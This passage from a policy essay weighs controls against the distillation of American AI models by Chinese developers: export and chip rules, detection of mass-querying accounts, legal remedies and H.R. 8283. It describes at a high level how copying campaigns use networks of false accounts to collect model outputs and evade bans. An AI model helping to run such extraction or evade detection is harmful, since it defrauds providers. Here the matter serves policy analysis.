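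The PLA's direct use of American outputs may matter less than what Chinese companies do. A unit that wanted a code model today could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than GPT-3.5 and needs no foreign account. If Moonshot or Alibaba improved its models by distilling Claude, the PLA can benefit without collecting any outputs itself. It is well established that military researchers have copied narrow skills from American models, and plausible that they gain more from commercial models that others trained by distillation. The public record doesn't show that any Chinese weapon or operation depends on either kind of copying.

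## Choosing controls and judging what they buy

A control helps only if it blocks the route by which a capability spreads. A Chinese army unit that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't need an account with an American company, so closing its accounts would achieve little. Helen Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) lists what frontier developers have to protect: the models themselves, and the algorithms, data and hardware behind them. She places distillation mainly under data, because a copier uses a model's answers as training examples. The table sorts the main controls in a similar way.

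| Control | Protects | Who uses or proposes it | Cost to honest users | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Outputs | Anthropic | They can't use it | Older models, rivals' own training |
| Hiding reasoning traces | Outputs | Most frontier developers | Answers are harder to check | Answers and actions with tools |
| Checking identity, detecting mass querying | Outputs | White House, CNAS | False alarms, less privacy | Use that a developer can't see |
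| Altering suspicious answers | Outputs | Some researchers | Worse outputs after a false alarm | Answers already collected |
| Security against theft | Weights | Toner | Very little | Outputs, published weights |
| Vetting staff, restricting technology transfer | Know-how | Toner (vetting), China (transfer) | Fewer foreign staff, slower research | What people remember or work out |
| Chip controls | Compute | US government, CNAS | Licences for some foreign data centres | Small copies, chips already abroad |

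### Keeping answers from copiers

Not selling access to a model is the surest way to protect its outputs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The stated purpose is to prevent misuse, but the pause also keeps the new models' answers from copiers. Anthropic's existing models remain available, and a slightly older model can be a good enough teacher. QwQ-32B taught students better than the stronger R1 did. Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic reduced this drawback with Mythos Preview by offering it to selected organisations.

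Hiding reasoning traces burdens customers much less, though they lose one way to check an answer. It protects mathematical reasoning better than tool use, because a copier can still see the teacher's actions when it uses tools.

To find copiers among ordinary customers, a provider can look at what an account asks, who holds it, where its traffic comes from and how it behaves over time. CNAS credits such checks with exposing the major campaigns, but concludes from the size of those campaigns that the checks aren't enough. Toner warns that stricter ones would also flag honest customers. Because copiers are rare, even an accurate check can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. If a fraction *b* of accounts belong to copiers, and the provider flags a fraction *h* of copiers and *f* of honest customers, the chance that a flagged account belongs to a copier is

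*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose copiers hold 1,000 of a million accounts, and the provider flags 95% of copiers and 1% of honest customers. It will flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers. These numbers are invented, but any provider with many customers has the same problem.

A second company's records would help a lot. If it checked the same customers equally well and its mistakes were unrelated to the first company's, about 900 copiers and 100 honest customers would fail both checks, so about 90% of the accounts flagged by both companies would belong to copiers. In practice, their mistakes would overlap more, because an honest research group that sends thousands of similar questions would look suspicious to both.

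CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, coded fingerprints that would let AI companies match suspicious activity without revealing what a customer wrote. The proposal is modelled on a database that technology companies use against terrorist content. Antitrust law makes AI companies cautious about working together in this way. According to Toner, they share some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but their lawyers advise them to limit what they share. Sokhansanj notes that Congress had extended that law's antitrust exemption only to 30 September 2026. Toner and CNAS both want the government to confirm that companies may work together on defence.

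The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about their customers, and Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' questions and answers with the companies that made the models. That promise protects the privacy of honest businesses, but it also means a model's developer may not see signs of a copying campaign.

A provider that isn't sure enough to close an account could instead alter the answers it sends to that account. In the trace-rewriting experiment, a small student model learned little more from altered traces than from bare answers. Altered traces would harm an honest customer less than a ban, as long as the final answers stayed correct. But if nine in ten flagged accounts were honest, most of the altered text would go to paying customers who didn't know it had been altered.

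### What the law protects

American law gives developers little claim to their models' answers. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), rules out copyright. It can protect a developer's software code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. Copyright covers a model's answers only when a person has contributed enough to count as their author. Patents are also a poor fit, because collecting a model's answers doesn't reproduce a patented system or enable anyone to use a patented method. The frontier companies haven't alleged patent infringement.

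Trade-secret law protects information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. A developer could argue that millions of answers, collected through a network of false accounts, reveal more than any ordinary customer could learn. Sokhansanj compares this with *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code, so Sokhansanj thinks a distillation claim is very unlikely to succeed.

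Toner is more open to the idea, and suggests that a company that uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if a copier had obtained complete reasoning traces that the developer keeps private. If OpenAI could prove its accusation that DeepSeek took hidden reasoning, that would therefore be a better basis for a lawsuit than a count of ordinary exchanges.

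The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, concerns how someone got access. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough to violate the Act, but returning under a false identity after a ban might be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records.

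Sokhansanj would base policy on this distinction, punishing fraudulent access without creating a property right in a model's answers. Such a right would let companies that trained their models on other people's work stop others from learning from theirs. But even a strong case is hard to enforce abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, according to CNAS.

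### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, imposes no penalties. In it, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promises to tell American companies about campaigns against them, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practice with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

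Congress has considered going further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, dates from 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for an amended version on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. Just Security says it might be added to the annual defence bill.

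Under H.R. 8283, the government would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models, and it would publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The president could also freeze their property in the United States but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped extracting capabilities.

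Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from buying a model's answers. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or access to a model as an item under its export rules, so an American provider might still be able to serve a listed company lawfully. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap with another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, and wants the president to use emergency powers to bar services to designated companies.

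The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $35 million through 2031. It estimates that American businesses would bear costs well below $214 million a year, because few people or entities would be affected. But the estimate dates from 28 May, two weeks before Anthropic accused Alibaba. Sanctions on one company of Alibaba's size could cost American firms more than sanctions on several small ones. Just Security also expects cloud providers to face substantial screening work, and American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models to face hard questions.

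In Taiwan, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can change at any time. Critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, with protection for open-source work and safety research. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists.

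That last change would make the bill more useful to an assessor. Just Security expects the required assessments to examine how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which the public record doesn't show. If the government published only names, outsiders would still rely mostly on the American companies' accounts.

### Guarding weights and know-how

A thief who takes the weights gets every skill in the model, including those its developer has decided not to sell. Toner says the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, which makes stealing them difficult but possible. She cites a 2024 RAND study that found many security improvements frontier companies could make immediately, and larger investments they would need against more sophisticated attackers. Better security mostly inconveniences a developer's own staff and has little effect on its customers. Security also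 matters more when a company withholds a model, since copiers then have no outputs to collect.

Know-how is harder to guard because it takes up little space. Toner points out that a valuable training secret may be a single sentence in a company's internal messages. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, became the first person convicted under the Economic Espionage Act in a case about AI. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips.

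Toner wants companies to have clearer legal permission to vet and monitor employees who have access to such secrets, since state employment law may discourage them from doing so. She warns against broad measures aimed at immigrants, because American AI depends heavily on foreign researchers. Vetting may catch someone who copies files, but engineers who legally change jobs will still take what they remember with them.

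Limits on publication need similar care. Toner thinks companies should disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue and why they think their precautions are sufficient. This information would help the public and governments far more than someone trying to copy the model. Details of a model's design, training recipe and datasets are more useful to a competitor, so a company can reasonably keep them private.

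China has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft of 16 October 2026 covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It exempts access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as well as technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. If the final rules keep these exceptions, they would limit the sharing of Chinese engineers' know-how, but foreign developers could still train their own models on a Chinese model's answers, the practice that American companies complain about.

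### Limiting compute

The US Commerce Department issued a new chip rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The Select Committee on the CCP says in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule will stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule also imposes licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so some of the cost will fall on data centres and customers there.

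Limiting access to chips targets the compute that a student needs for reinforcement learning, which a teacher's answers can't supply. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. The figure comes from unnamed sources and describes an extreme case, but it is a rare estimate from the follower's side of how much time a control might add.

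Chip controls also make distillation more attractive. CNAS lists distillation among the ways Chinese developers have tried to overcome their shortage of compute, since it lets them generate training data on American computers and save their own for other work. A government that restricts chips therefore has more reason to protect outputs too. But a shortage of chips would hardly slow someone who wants to copy one narrow skill with a small set of examples, as in the *s1* experiment.

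### One leak among several

Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and she doesn't want it to dominate policy. A company that focuses on finding distillers may do less to detect cyberattacks, for example, or to stop someone from stealing the whole model. She prefers measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

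CNAS replies that frontier companies have already invested heavily in protecting their weights and that distillation gets around those defences. It also argues that policymakers can't wait for complete evidence. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that additional money should go to stopping distillation. Toner supports several of the measures that CNAS recommends. She and CNAS differ mainly over sanctions and other measures that address only distillation. The value of those measures depends on how much distillation contributes. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test whether distillation improves dangerous skills, and whether existing open-weight models already provide them, before Congress adopts stronger rules.

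Nathan Lambert warns against overreaction in *The distillation panic*. Sokhansanj cites his point that distillation helps developers train smaller models, which are often open. A broad ban could harm that work, and Lambert's example of a model that learns from text converted by another distilled model shows how hard it would be to decide what the ban should cover. A supporter of H.R. 8283 can respond that the bill targets foreign entities and that the White House also values legitimate distillation. This addresses much of the concern about American researchers, but not about American companies that depend on Chinese open models.

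*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act. The House bill, made public in October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards against distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to distinguish such attacks from the ordinary exchange of ideas and models among developers.

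### Is nuclear non-proliferation the right model?

Some AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against copying the nuclear system because AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, and no AI input is as scarce or easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. A somewhat better model is only somewhat more useful, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The essay describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere.

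Advanced chips are the obvious counterexample. The essay acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, but it considers this concentration temporary and points to large-scale smuggling into China. It also accepts that export controls can give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up. Nuclear controls may not have provided much more than a delay either, if Kemp is right that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help. AI controls could be worth having even if they only delayed the spread of a capability.

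The claim that AI becomes useful gradually is true in general but less true of particular dangerous skills. An exploit that almost works doesn't let an attacker in. In July, Kimi K3 had some of the abilities needed to write exploits but never took full control of a target. The essay also says it is uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction is a real or hypothetical risk. That was fair in June 2025, but it is harder to defend after AISI's results on troubleshooting laboratory work.

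The essay is more persuasive about inspection. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model would fit on one ordinary hard drive, so no inspector could expect to find every copy. The essay recommends building on existing safety regulators and standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications. These bodies could set rules for a hospital or an airline that uses AI, but they would have little influence over a criminal with a downloaded model. Governments can do the most about dangerous skills before anyone publishes the weights.

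### What a few months are worth

Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that every month in which the United States keeps adversaries from stealing its progress is a month to build safeguards. That is true only if somebody uses the month to build them. Suppose a frontier model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, and a copy that anyone can download follows after *L* months. Defenders start repairing the affected software *s* months after the frontier model appears and take *D* months to finish. If a control delays the copy by *d* months, the number of months in which attackers have the copy and the software is still vulnerable is

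max(0, *s* + *D* − *L* − *d*)

The timeline uses a lag of six months, about the time an open-weight model took to match the Mythos models on AISI's network tests. The other numbers are invented. Defenders need ten months, and the control adds three.

| Month | No control | Control, defenders start at once | Control, defenders start late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Frontier model appears, defenders start | Frontier model appears, defenders start | Frontier model appears |
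| 3 | | | Defenders start |
| 6 | Copy appears | | |
| 9 | | Copy appears | Copy appears |
| 10 | Defenders finish | Defenders finish | |
| 13 | | | Defenders finish |
| Months exposed | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In the last column, the control achieves nothing because it delays the defenders by three months as well as the copy. This could happen if a developer withheld its model from everyone, including the people who repair software. Giving defenders early access avoids their delay. The control also achieves nothing if defenders need only five months, since they would finish before the copy appeared even without it. If some machines are never repaired, the control postpones attacks on them but doesn't prevent any.

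A control has to slow every capable follower to gain this time. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test of exploits, so holding back Moonshot alone would probably have gained defenders very little. The same applies to leaders. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled the effect of this delay and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later at the median.

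Delays from several controls don't simply add up either. If a laboratory needs three months to replace a teacher's answers and five months to find more chips, and can do both at once, the two controls together delay it by five months, not eight. Stopping distillation adds to the delay only if the laboratory can find the chips in less than three months.

Representative Pat Harrigan, the bill's other sponsor, worries more about money than time. He told CyberScoop that China may prefer to stay six to twelve months behind, copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost, and overtake the United States if its AI market falters. The published evidence doesn't support savings that large for a whole laboratory, because followers still pay for their own experiments and reinforcement learning. But if he is right about the strategy, a control that gains defenders no time could still be useful, because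 it would make followers pay for more of their own research.
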